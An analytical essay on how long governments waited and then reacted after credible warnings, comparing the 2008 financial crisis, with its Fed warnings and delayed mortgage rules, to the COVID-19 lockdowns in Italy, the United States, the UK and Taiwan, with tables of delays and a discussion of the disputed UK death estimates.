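On 29 June 2005, five economists from the Federal Reserve and its regional banks gave presentations on house prices to the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Their slides and charts are in the Fed's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee June 29-30, 2005 Presentation Materials* (2005).

Joshua Gallin compared house prices with rents, much as an investor compares a share's price with its dividends. The ratio of prices to rents was very high by historical standards, and he concluded that houses might be overvalued by as much as 20%. He could not rule out further rapid gains or a rapid fall. Richard Peach presented a price index for new homes of constant quality, which had been rising more slowly than the usual index.

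Andreas Lehnert looked at who would bear the losses. Interest-only loans in private mortgage securities had grown from $54 billion to $296 billion in two years, but still made up only 3.6% of mortgage debt. If prices fell by 30%, about 35% of borrowers would owe more than their homes were worth. But most borrowers had substantial equity at the time, and Lehnert described the pools of loans behind the securities as risky but "exceptionally transparent". Within three years, investors' inability to tell what was in such securities helped cause the panic.

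Glenn Rudebusch recommended that the Fed raise interest rates against a bubble only if it could identify the bubble, its collapse would do damage that later rate cuts could not readily repair, and interest rates were a good tool for deflating the bubble.

John Williams addressed the second question with an economic model. A 20% fall in house prices would destroy $3.6 trillion of household wealth, equal to 30% of a year's national output. He thought the overvaluation of shares in early 2000 had been twice as large a problem, and the recession that followed had been mild. In his mildest scenario, in which the Fed followed a standard formula for setting rates, unemployment peaked at about 5.4%. In the harshest, where households also cut their spending and long-term borrowing became more expensive, it reached about 6%. Better-timed rate cuts could prevent most of that increase, although the Fed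 might have to cut rates below 1%.

House prices fell by about 28% between April 2006 and August 2010, on an index that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reproduced. This was only moderately more than the fall Williams had modelled. Unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, even though the Fed had cut its rate almost to zero. The main omission from Williams's three scenarios was the failure of a large financial firm.

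According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2005), committee members noted that financial institutions had comfortable amounts of capital and that securities had passed much of the mortgage risk on to other investors. They thought that responding directly to possible mispricing was very unlikely to help. Jack Guynn, president of the Atlanta Fed, reported that his bank supervisors saw "an accident waiting to happen" in his region, but added that the local excesses probably posed no systemic national risk (Salon's *Alan Greenspan's housing bubble coffee break* (2011)). A month later Yellen (2005), then president of the San Francisco Fed, said that a large fall in house prices would probably affect the economy through household wealth and interest rates "rather than through widespread financial disruptions", which would give the Fed time to react. Beckner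 (2012) reports from the transcripts that in 2006 Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor, told the committee it was "a good thing that housing is cooling".

In the presentations, the government's own experts credibly warned the people in charge of interest rates that prices could fall, but the presentations also reassured them about the danger to the financial system. Williams (2015) reflected that by the mid-2000s the boom was already too far advanced to avoid a bad outcome.

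### Falling prices or a failing system

Outside the government, several economists were more worried. Baker and Rosnick (2005), in *The Evidence for a Housing Bubble*, argued that population and income could not explain the boom. Homebuilding was more than 40% above its earlier average while population growth was slowing. Robert Shiller of Yale University had studied house prices back to 1890 and found nothing comparable to the recent rise. In 2003 he and Karl Case still thought a nationwide fall unlikely. By early 2005, in the second edition of *Irrational Exuberance*, Shiller warned that large price falls could bankrupt many households, then some financial institutions, and possibly cause a worldwide recession. He later wrote that he had feared being accused of alarmism and had expressed his concerns only gently while on an advisory panel of the New York Fed.

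Unlike Shiller, who started from house prices, Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), started from the banks. On 27 August 2005 he presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, with Greenspan among the guests. Rajan argued that bonuses encouraged fund managers and bankers to take risks that earned a little extra in most years but lost enormous sums in a few. Managers also copied one another, so they would all lose at once. Banks had sold many of their simpler risks but kept some of the most complicated ones, and they relied on markets for cash in an emergency. If doubts arose about which banks were sound, they might stop lending to each other, and a full-blown crisis could follow. This is close to what happened, but Rajan considered such a meltdown unlikely, gave no date, and did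 not single out mortgages. He mainly proposed changing how managers were paid. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, told the conference that the paper's premise was largely misguided.

Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, connected the two dangers. On 7 September 2006 he told an audience at the IMF that a housing bust would bring a deep recession, that mortgage securities would unravel, and that the losses could cripple investment banks and the two giant mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. His listeners were sceptical, partly because he had a reputation for gloom. In February 2008 he predicted more specifically that one or two large investment banks might fail, and Bear Stearns collapsed within six weeks.

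The table gives the waiting time for each warning up to two possible triggers, the market freeze of 9 August 2007 and Lehman's failure.

| Warning | What it predicted | To August 2007 | To Lehman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gramlich to Greenspan, about 2000 | Abuse of borrowers | about 7 years | about 8 years |
| FBI, 17 September 2004 | Large losses from fraud | 1,056 days | 1,459 days |
| Shiller's book, early 2005 | Falling prices, perhaps some bank failures | about 2½ years | about 3½ years |
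| Fed staff, 29 June 2005 | Possible 20% overvaluation of houses | 771 days | 1,174 days |
| Rajan, 27 August 2005 | Small chance of a financial meltdown | 712 days | 1,115 days |
| Roubini, 7 September 2006 | Housing bust, deep recession, failing banks | 336 days | 739 days |

Of the warnings about the financial system, Rajan's most clearly reached people with the power to act on it. Shiller wrote for the public, and Roubini's audience at the IMF had no power over American banks.

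### The power to regulate mortgages, 1994 to 2008

The Fed could restrict bad mortgages without foreseeing a crash. The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 gave it authority to ban unfair and deceptive mortgage lending. The Fed's rules under the act applied to every lender, including companies it did not supervise.

In 2000 the Fed held hearings on abusive lending, and its staff drafted two proposals. One would have barred lenders from granting any mortgage based on the house's value alone, without considering whether the borrower could repay. The other targeted deception, such as having customers sign blank documents. *Credit Expansion*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, describes how Fed officials rejected both. Scott Alvarez, the Fed's general counsel, told the commission that they feared a broad rule would stop honest loans and a detailed one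 would be easy for lenders to get around.

In December 2001 the Fed made smaller changes, lowering the interest rate at which a loan counted as high-cost and bringing an abusive type of credit insurance under the act. In the Federal Reserve's *Oral History Interview Edward M. Gramlich* (2007), Gramlich called the insurance rule a striking success, because almost all banks soon stopped selling it. The lower threshold achieved much less. The Fed's economists had expected the share of subprime loans under the act's protections to rise from 12% to as much as 38%, but lenders adjusted their rates and fees to stay below the limits. By late 2005 it was clear that the rules would cover only about 1% of subprime loans.

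The Fed also made little use of inspections and the courts. Between 2000 and Greenspan's departure in 2006, it referred only three institutions to the Justice Department for discrimination in mortgage lending. Its staff had proposed a trial programme to examine lending companies owned by banking groups, the idea Gramlich supported. Greenspan told the inquiry that the Fed lacked the resources, and that a partial examination would give lenders an undeserved seal of approval. Other officials worried that inspections would put these companies at a disadvantage against independent lenders, which the Fed could not inspect. The inquiry gave little weight to the argument about resources, because the Fed pays its own costs from the interest on its bonds and did not have to ask Congress for money.

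Shortly before he died in 2007, Gramlich defended the Fed. He said that more than half of the loans came from independent lenders, so examining the banks' affiliates would have done some good but missed the main problem. His own 2004 speech suggests that such inspections would have covered more of the market at the time that mattered. Among specialist subprime lenders in 2002, affiliates of banking groups made 43% of the loans and independent companies only 12%. His defence also doesn't address the Fed's power to write rules, which applied to independent companies too. Sheila Bair, who led the agency that insures US bank deposits, told the inquiry that a Fed rule requiring every lender to document that borrowers could repay was the "one bullet" that might have prevented the crisis.

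The trial inspections finally began in July 2007. On 14 July 2008 the Fed adopted a rule banning lenders from making higher-priced mortgages without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. The rule covered virtually all ordinary subprime loans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Highlights of Final Rule Amending Home Mortgage Provisions of Regulation Z* (2008). It closely resembled the proposal that officials had rejected about eight years earlier, and it came 14 years after Congress had granted the power. The subprime market had shut down a year before the Fed adopted the rule, which did not take effect until 1 October 2009 (Consumer Compliance Outlook's *News from Washington*).

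### From the market freeze to the rescue

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Banks became reluctant to lend to each other. The European Central Bank lent them about €95 billion that day, and the Fed supplied $62 billion over two days. In December the Fed began auctioning longer loans to banks.

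Bear Stearns, the fifth-largest US investment bank, had been borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. In March 2008 its lenders withdrew within days. The Fed made it an emergency loan on 14 March, and on 16 March agreed to finance about $30 billion of its assets so that JPMorgan Chase, a larger bank, would buy it. The government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on 7 September and let Lehman fail on 15 September. On 16 September the Fed lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG.

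The Treasury then asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets. It could move quickly partly because officials had sketched such a plan in April. On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205, and share prices fell by about 7% that day. The Senate passed a revised version on 1 October. The House passed it on 3 October, and President Bush signed it within hours. The Treasury soon decided to put money directly into banks by buying their shares, as Britain was already planning to do. It made the first purchases, worth $115 billion, on 28 October.

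| Measure | Date | Days after 9 August 2007 | Days after Lehman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First emergency lending by central banks | 9 August 2007 | 0 | – |
| Bear Stearns rescue agreed | 16 March 2008 | 220 | – |
| Takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 7 September 2008 | 395 | – |
| Loan to AIG | 16 September 2008 | 404 | 1 |
| Rescue law enacted | 3 October 2008 | 421 | 18 |
| Bank share purchases announced | 14 October 2008 | 432 | 29 |
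| First bank shares bought | 28 October 2008 | 446 | 43 |

If Lehman's failure is the trigger, the reaction time is 18 days to the rescue law, or 43 days to its execution. If August 2007 is the trigger, the reaction time is less than a day if the first central bank loans count as decisive action. But the loans gave banks cash, when many also needed capital to absorb their losses, and the crisis continued to worsen for over a year. It therefore makes more sense to measure to the rescue law, which gives 421 days.

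The rescue law came 1,133 days after Rajan's paper, whichever event is treated as the trigger. If the trigger is Lehman's collapse, 98% of that time passed before it, and the government appears to have missed the danger but acted quickly once the trigger came. If the trigger is August 2007, the share falls to 63%, and the government appears slow to act even after the danger had become visible.

Lehman fits the definition of a trigger better, because officials continued to underestimate the danger after August 2007. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Bernanke and Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, assured the public throughout that summer that the subprime trouble would stay contained. Days before Bear Stearns collapsed, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulated the investment banks, said he was comfortable with their capital. The Treasury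 did not understand the full condition of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac until August 2008. Still, defining the trigger by what officials believed favors those who were slow to understand, so the 421 days belong in the range.

If the crisis is treated as a series of steps, the response to each can be timed separately. Central banks responded the same day credit markets froze, and the Fed rescued Bear Stearns and AIG within days of learning that each was about to fail. The slowest step, which needed a vote in Congress, took less than three weeks.

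### The dispute over whether the crisis was avoidable

*The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that financiers and officials had ignored warnings. Its prime example was the Fed's failure to set mortgage standards. It conceded that senior officials had not realised a housing collapse could threaten the entire financial system. The six Democrats on the commission, which Congress had set up, endorsed the report, but the four Republicans did not.

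The Republicans had published their own preliminary findings in *Financial Crisis Primer* in December 2010 (Thomas, Hennessey and colleagues, 2010). Three of them, Bill Thomas, Keith Hennessey and Douglas Holtz-Eakin, then wrote a joint dissent. They argued that the majority had produced an "account of bad events" without explaining which of them had mattered. They mainly objected that lax American regulation could not be the whole explanation, because several European countries with different regulators had also had housing bubbles and bank failures. They put more weight on a worldwide glut of cheap credit and on banks that had all made the same bet. The fourth Republican, Peter Wallison, dissented separately and blamed government policies that encouraged lending to riskier borrowers. His argument also implies that the crisis was avoidable, though by different means. The members therefore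 disagreed more about the cause than about whether better policy would have helped.

Bernanke offered a different defence, telling the inquiry that regulators could not have anticipated the "perfect storm" that had occurred (Worth). He had earlier said that all bubbles look obvious in retrospect, and that economists had disagreed at the time about whether this was one (Bernanke (2010)). Greenspan said in a television interview that he "really didn't get it until very late in 2005 and 2006". A policy institute replied in American Banker's *Viewpoint* that it had discussed subprime lending with him at length in 2002.

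Officials have a good case that they were not adequately warned of the scale of the crisis. Only a few warnings described a failure of the financial system, and none gave both a date and a mechanism precise enough to justify rescuing banks in advance. But the case for requiring lenders to check that borrowers could repay did not depend on such a forecast. The Fed's own staff argued for this in 2000, citing abuses that borrowers had described at public hearings, and if they had been wrong, the result would have been some lost lending. Bernanke accepted much of this argument, telling the inquiry that weak mortgage regulation was the Fed's most severe failure in the crisis. The rule might not have prevented the crisis altogether, since Ireland and Spain also had property crashes, but it would probably have left American banks with far fewer bad loans.

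## COVID-19 from the first reports to the first lockdowns

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease that spread from the Chinese city of Wuhan at the end of 2019 and killed more than three million people within a year and a half. Almost every government received the same official warnings on the same days, so we can compare how long they took to act. Speed also mattered more than it had in the years leading up to the attacks of 11 September or the financial crisis, because those dangers built up over years, while the number of people with COVID-19 could double in less than a week.

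### The warnings of January 2020

On 30 December 2019 Wuhan's health commission sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices about patients with pneumonia of unknown origin. The news was public within a day. The chronology below is from *COVID-19*, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's report on an inquiry that the WHO's member states requested.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
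| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan publishes a bulletin on 27 cases, and the WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 5 January 2020 | The WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | Chinese scientists' genetic sequence of the virus becomes public |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that the virus spreads between people |
| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan, with 830 reported cases and 25 deaths |
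| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

The reports of 31 December came from people with relevant knowledge, but they gave a minister little to act on. Doctors did not know what caused the illness, and nobody had confirmed the early signs that it spread between people. The warning became much more specific between 20 and 23 January, when Chinese experts announced on television that the virus was spreading between people, and the authorities locked down a city of 11 million. On 30 January the WHO declared a Public Health Emergency of International Concern, its highest level of alert. The declaration went to every government and clearly passes all three tests for a credible warning.

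The Independent Panel thinks this alarm should have come sooner. The WHO's committee of outside experts was split when it met on 22 and 23 January, but the panel thinks the outbreak probably already met the criteria for an emergency. It also argues that the WHO could have told countries to assume that the virus spread between people unless the evidence showed otherwise. The WHO followed the principles of the International Health Regulations and based its advice on the evidence it had. That is a poor rule for a new respiratory virus, which may reach several more countries before the evidence is conclusive.

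Even the WHO's declaration of an international emergency on 30 January had little effect. It came without a recommendation to restrict travel, and many governments apparently did not understand that it was the strongest alarm the WHO could raise. The International Health Regulations do not define the word "pandemic", but the WHO used it on 11 March, 41 days after the declaration, partly because it was alarmed by governments' inaction.

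### The delay in Italy, the United States and the UK

On 31 January, the day after the WHO's declaration, Italy stopped flights from China, and the United States announced it would bar most foreigners who had recently been there. Neither measure kept the virus out. On 21 February, Italian officials reported a cluster of local infections in Lombardy. Two days later the government sealed off 11 northern towns, and on 9 March it announced a national lockdown.

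President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March and three days later asked people to avoid groups of more than ten, but the US federal government never ordered a lockdown. California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March, and most other states followed by early April.

On 12 March, the UK government asked people with a persistent cough or a fever to isolate themselves. On 16 March it advised everyone to reduce social contact, and on 23 March it ordered people to stay at home.

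The table gives the total delay in days. For the United States it uses California's order, because the earlier federal guidelines were only advice.

| Clock starts at | Italy (9 March) | United States (19 March) | UK (23 March) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reports, 31 December | 69 | 79 | 83 |
| WHO alert to governments, 5 January | 64 | 74 | 78 |
| Spread between people confirmed, 20 January | 49 | 59 | 63 |
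| WHO emergency declaration, 30 January | 39 | 49 | 53 |

The UK's trigger came around 13 March. By then, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates and that the epidemic could overwhelm hospitals. The waiting time was 73 days from the first reports, or 43 from the WHO's declaration, and the reaction time was 10 days. Italy's trigger was the cluster in Lombardy, which gives a waiting time of 52 or 22 days and a reaction time of 17. The United States had no equally clear trigger. A reasonable choice is 11 March, when the WHO used the word "pandemic" and Trump announced a ban on most travel from Europe. That date gives a waiting time of 71 or 41 days and a reaction time of 8.

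Italy had the shortest total delay but the longest reaction time. It was the first European country with a large outbreak, so its government had few examples to follow. The UK locked down two weeks after Italy, having had the chance to watch what was happening there.

If the advice of 16 March counts as government action, the UK's total delay falls to 76 or 46 days and its reaction time to 3 days. The dates of the advice and of the legal lockdown both belong in the record, because many people in the UK changed their behaviour before the law required it.

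### Why a week matters when cases double

If the number of cases doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days:

**number of cases = starting number × 2^(t/d)**

Each doubling adds as many cases as there had been in total before it. A delay of a given length therefore does far more damage late in the growth than early on, even though the growth rate is constant.

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time, which scientists could only estimate in March 2020. In a letter to the UK inquiry, julesandjames (2023), a blog, disputed the account that Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had given of those estimates. The letter explained that revising the doubling time from five days to three would have made the problem much larger and more urgent. The formula shows by how much. These are the numbers by which cases multiply during a delay:

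| Length of delay | Doubling every 5 days | Doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 days | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 10 days | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| 14 days | 7.0 | 25.4 |

The UK took ten days to react. If unchecked, cases would have quadrupled in that time at the slower growth rate and increased tenfold at the faster one.

The doubling time also determines how long a government has left. Suppose hospitals can cope with 16 times their current number of COVID-19 patients. Reaching that number takes four doublings, so the hospitals would be full in 20 days at the slower rate but in 12 at the faster one. A minister who believed the slower estimate might plan to announce restrictions in two weeks and find the hospitals already full.

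Real epidemics follow the formula only for a while, because people start to avoid one another and those who have recovered are harder to infect. Researchers therefore need a more detailed model to estimate the harm a delay caused.

### The UK's lost month

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on the government's decisions, the *Module 2 Report*, on 20 November 2025. In her statement on the report, the inquiry's chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, summed up the response as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". Scientific advisers had become aware that China had many more serious cases than it was reporting, and that the virus had spread beyond the country. The governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch it. It was also becoming clear that the system for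 testing people and tracing their contacts was too small for a pandemic.

None of this made the governments move faster. Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair any meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, that month, and work slowed during the school half-term holiday, according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). The health department had given misleading assurances about how well prepared the country was. Ministers could not tell how far the virus had already spread because few tests were available.

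In Hallett's view, the governments had no choice but to lock down by the second half of March, but only because they had done too little before. She does not argue that lockdowns are a good policy. She thinks that if the governments had introduced the advisory measures of 16 March earlier, when there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. At the least, they would have had time to see whether the advice was working. None of the four governments had planned for a lockdown or had a strategy for ending one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) rejects the criticism that the lockdown itself was a mistake.

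In the finding that drew the most attention, the inquiry concluded that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000.

### Where the figure of 23,000 comes from

The estimate is from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They built a model that divided the population of each English health region by age, and then into people who could still catch the virus, people carrying it and people who had recovered. It represented hospitals and care homes separately. They fitted the model to records of deaths, tests, hospital admissions and antibody surveys. In the fitted model, each infected person initially infected 2.8 others on average. By mid-April, during the lockdown, that number had fallen to 0.68, which is below the level of 1 at which an epidemic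 starts to shrink.

The researchers then moved the start of the lockdown and ran the model again:

| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths by 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | – |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The inquiry estimated by subtraction that an earlier lockdown could have prevented 23,000 deaths. On these figures, the number could be anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000.

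Waiting another week would have added about 84,000 deaths, three to four times as many as locking down a week earlier would have prevented. When the lockdown ended mattered much less than when it started. Knock and colleagues estimated that lifting it two weeks earlier would have added 9,400 deaths by December, and lifting it two weeks later would have prevented 8,300. They also warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune. The government could have avoided this by bringing its autumn measures forward as well.

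A second model, in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, gave a larger effect. In it, acting a week earlier reduces confirmed cases in England by 74% and total deaths by about 34,000 by 1 June, and cuts the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. Acting two weeks earlier reduces cases by 93%. Both case reductions are close to what the formula gives for a doubling time of about 3.6 days. Knock and colleagues found a smaller reduction in deaths, perhaps partly because their model includes care home outbreaks. Infections in care homes kept rising after the lockdown began, and care homes accounted for an estimated 28% of deaths by August.

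### Criticism of the estimate

In February 2026 the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation objected to how the inquiry had presented the figure. Its *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* found that the executive summary overstated the figure's certainty by writing that modelling "has established" what would have happened, and that the summary could mislead readers about what the figure measured. Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, confirmed that the team had modelled both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March as starting a week earlier. The scenario was therefore voluntary measures on 9 March followed by a lockdown on 16 March. A reader of the summary would assume that only the lockdown had moved.

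In the inquiry's reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted that the word "established" was too definitive. But he stood by the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, because the inquiry had based it on all its evidence and not on one model.

In *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Johnston (2026) reported a broader attack by two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson. They pointed out that the model rests on untestable assumptions about how fast the virus was spreading in early March and how people would have reacted to earlier restrictions. Many people had already cut down on travel and social contact before 23 March, so the effect of the law itself is hard to isolate. Heneghan and Jefferson also objected, wrongly, that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal. *Science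 Translational Medicine* published it in July 2021.

Their point about behaviour is a good one, because if voluntary changes were already slowing the epidemic, moving only the legal order earlier would have saved fewer lives than the model suggests. The advice might also have worked less well on 9 March, four days after the first death in England, when people had less reason to be afraid. However, evidence from other countries suggests that legal orders changed behaviour further. Summan and Nandi (2021), in *Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission*, used mobile phone data to compare countries that locked down within 30 days of their first case with similar countries that did not. Within two days, the time people spent at home rose relative to the comparison countries by about 7% under an ordinary lockdown and about 9% under a strict one, with measures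 such as curfews or fines.

An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) went further and argued that lockdowns hardly worked. It cited a review in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and another study that found no fewer excess deaths in countries that had acted earlier. If these results are right, an effect of 48% from a single week is hard to believe. But the average effect of a lockdown differs from the effect of introducing a whole set of measures, including voluntary ones, earlier, when there were far fewer cases. Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret, because governments with the worst outbreaks had the strongest reason to act.

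The direction of the estimate seems much more reliable than its size, because in a growing epidemic any measures that work will prevent more deaths if they start sooner. The model moved the advice and the law earlier together, which even helps in estimating the harm from delay in general, since a more alert government would probably have brought both forward. The figure is much weaker evidence on whether the law was necessary.

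### How other governments compared

Governments closed schools an average of 13 days after detecting their first case, according to Summan and Nandi. On average, they imposed international travel bans after 18 days and national lockdowns after 21. Summan and Nandi took the dates from two databases of government measures up to the end of April 2020. The averages cover 137 countries for school closures and 79 for lockdowns. They counted the delay as zero if a country acted before its first case, and excluded measures that applied only to a province or city.

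*The relationship between time to a high COVID-19 response level and timing* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) scored the strictness of each government's measures from 0 to 100. In 148 countries, governments took an average of 26 days from the first reported case to reach a score above 80. The median was 20 days, so a minority of slow countries raised the average. Countries that reached this level sooner also tended to pass the peak of new cases sooner.

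These delays are much shorter than the 53 days between the WHO's declaration and the UK lockdown, but they are counted from each country's first detected case, which is closer to a trigger than to a warning. The date of that case also depends on testing, so a country that tested little may have found its first case late and then appeared to react quickly. The index, in turn, makes some early and successful responses look slow. Japan and Singapore, for example, began to act before 13 January and then kept moderate restrictions for months, without needing the strictest ones.

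Countries that experts had rated as better prepared for epidemics were slower to act. Summan and Nandi found that countries scoring above the median on the Global Health Security Index, which ranks epidemic readiness, took an average of 22 days to introduce a measure, while those below it took 10. The gap between high-income countries, at 22 days, and low-income countries, at 9, was almost identical. When the researchers adjusted for income, region, population and other differences, the link with preparedness was weaker, and it was statistically significant in only three of their six models.

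One explanation is that governments with good hospitals thought they could safely wait. Another is that the virus reached rich, well-connected countries first, when they could learn less from others. The rankings were a poor guide to what happened. The United States had the highest overall score on the index, but it scored zero for public confidence in government. The Independent Panel concluded that such rankings had given too little weight to political leadership, trust and the ability to act quickly.

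Bel, Gasulla and Mazaira‐Font (2021), in *The Effect of Health and Economic Costs on Governments' Policy Responses*, found support for the first explanation. They studied the 36 mostly wealthy members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and measured delay by the number of known cases per million people when a government first took at least two hard measures, such as closing borders and schools. This allows countries to be compared at the same stage of their epidemics. Governments that spent more on health care waited until they had more cases. So did those whose economies relied heavily on trade and tourism, which had more to lose from closing borders.

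The same study contains evidence that governments followed one another. Countries acted at lower case counts if others already had hard measures in place when their own first cases appeared. This factor accounted for about a fifth of what the model could explain. Ma and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in time, since outside a few Asian countries most governments moved to strict measures only after the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. They took this as a sign that the announcement had prompted governments to act. It may have, but Italy had announced its national lockdown two days earlier, and cases were rising steeply in many places at once. Copying is also hard to distinguish from learning, because a government that closed its schools after seeing Italy's hospitals fill up may have been imitating its neighbours or responding sensibly to new evidence.

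### Taiwan's early action

Taiwan acted without waiting for other countries. It had good reason to expect a severe epidemic, because it lies about 130 km from the Chinese coast, more than 400,000 of its people worked in China, and almost three million Chinese visitors had come in 2019. But by 28 April 2020, it had only 429 confirmed cases and 6 deaths in a population of 24 million, and its schools and businesses had stayed open apart from short interruptions.

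According to *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19* (Su and Han, 2020), Taiwan's disease control agency noticed reports on 31 December of seven unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan and emailed the WHO about them. The same day, it tightened border controls on the assumption that the disease might spread between people. The Independent Panel later wished the WHO had recommended this precaution. Two days later, an expert committee drew up the first stage of a prevention strategy. Hospitals had to report severe pneumonia in anyone arriving from Wuhan, and inspectors checked passengers for fever.

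On 20 January, a day before identifying its first infected traveller, Taiwan activated a central command centre that could direct several ministries. On 31 January the government took over all domestic production of surgical masks, and from 6 February it rationed them through health insurance cards. Travellers in quarantine received free meals at official sites and about US$30 a day. Officials monitored those quarantining at home through their mobile phones, and the police could check on anyone whose signal disappeared.

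Taiwan acted on the warning alone, so there is no trigger to measure from. The total delay is less than a day if the first border controls count as decisive action, or 20 days if opening the command centre does.

Much of Taiwan's response depended on earlier outbreaks. SARS, a related and deadlier disease, had struck Taiwan in 2003, and an influenza pandemic had followed in 2009, so the government already had a command structure and a communicable disease law. Many people already wore masks when they were ill and were willing to follow experts' advice and share their data for a limited time. Taiwan is also an island, which makes its borders easier to control, and phone tracking on this scale would meet more resistance in some other countries. Taiwan's success alone is not enough evidence to determine which of these advantages mattered most.

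Taiwan could also act on weak evidence because its first steps caused little disruption. If the Wuhan cases had turned out to be harmless, those steps would have done little more than take up some inspectors' time and inconvenience travellers.

### The costs of acting and the case against lockdowns

Hallett acknowledges that the UK's lockdowns interrupted children's education, delayed the diagnosis of other illnesses, damaged people's mental health and increased inequality. Even a government that is sure a lockdown will save lives has to ask whether the same money and effort could save more lives in other ways.

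*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) argues that it could have. The paper starts from a prediction of half a million UK deaths with minimal restrictions and subtracts the deaths that occurred, which leaves about 300,000 lives that the measures might have saved. Victims lost about ten years of life on average, so this comes to 3 million years. The paper puts the cost in extra borrowing and lost output at £1 trillion or more, which is at least £333,000 per year of life. The UK's health service normally approves a new medicine only if it costs no more than about £30,000 per year of life gained.

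They also argue that the economic damage may shorten lives. After the 2008 financial crisis, the gap in life expectancy between the richest tenth of areas in England and the rest widened by seven to nine weeks per person. Across the UK, that would amount to 9 to 12 million years of life, at least three times what they think the COVID-19 measures could have saved. If the economic shock of 2020 has a similar effect, the response could lead to the loss of more years of life than it saved.

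The first calculation shows that the cost was enormous, but it attributes all the extra borrowing and lost output to the government's measures. Wood and colleagues themselves accept that some of the harm would have happened under any response. Frightened people would have stayed away from shops and restaurants even without an order, and full hospitals would have turned away other patients. The argument about life expectancy is more speculative, because it assumes that the economic shock caused most of the widening in the gap after 2008 and that a very different shock would have the same effect.

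These objections are also mainly about whether to lock down rather than when to act. If restrictions have to last until cases fall to a manageable level, starting when there are fewer cases can make them shorter. In the model where starting a week earlier halved the time in lockdown, it also reduced deaths. The choice is harder earlier, when cases are few and a government cannot yet tell whether milder measures would be enough. In February 2020, more testing, contact tracing and checks on travellers would have cost the UK far less than the lockdown it imposed in March, even if the virus had turned out to be less dangerous than scientists feared.

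## What delays governments after a credible warning

In each of the three crises, governments took decisive action within four weeks of the trigger, but most of the delay came before it.

| Crisis | Waiting time | Trigger | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks | 36 days to about 6 years | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 26 days, to the strikes on Afghanistan |
| Financial crisis | 739 days to about 8 years | Lehman's failure, 15 September 2008 | 18 days, to the rescue law |
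| COVID-19, Italy | 22 to 52 days | Lombardy cluster, 21 February 2020 | 17 days, to the national lockdown |
| COVID-19, United States | 41 to 71 days | WHO's use of "pandemic" and the ban on travel from Europe, 11 March 2020 | 8 days, to California's order |
| COVID-19, UK | 43 to 73 days | New estimates of case numbers, about 13 March 2020 | 10 days, to the lockdown |

Reaction times range from 8 to 26 days, and waiting times from 22 days to about eight years. Waiting took longer than reacting in every row. Reacting took longer only if we count the financial crisis from Roubini's warning and treat the market freeze of August 2007 as the trigger, which gives 336 days of waiting and 421 of reacting.

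In these crises, governments mostly acted because the danger had arrived, so how long they waited depended on how quickly the danger grew. COVID-19 took weeks to grow, and risky mortgages took years. A short wait therefore does not mean that a government was alert.

### Believing, agreeing and carrying out

A government that receives a warning has to believe it, agree on a response and carry it out. The management scholars Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman describe almost the same steps for companies, which they call recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation, according to West's summary in *Best In Brief*. The steps overlap, since people who dislike the likely response are harder to convince of the danger.

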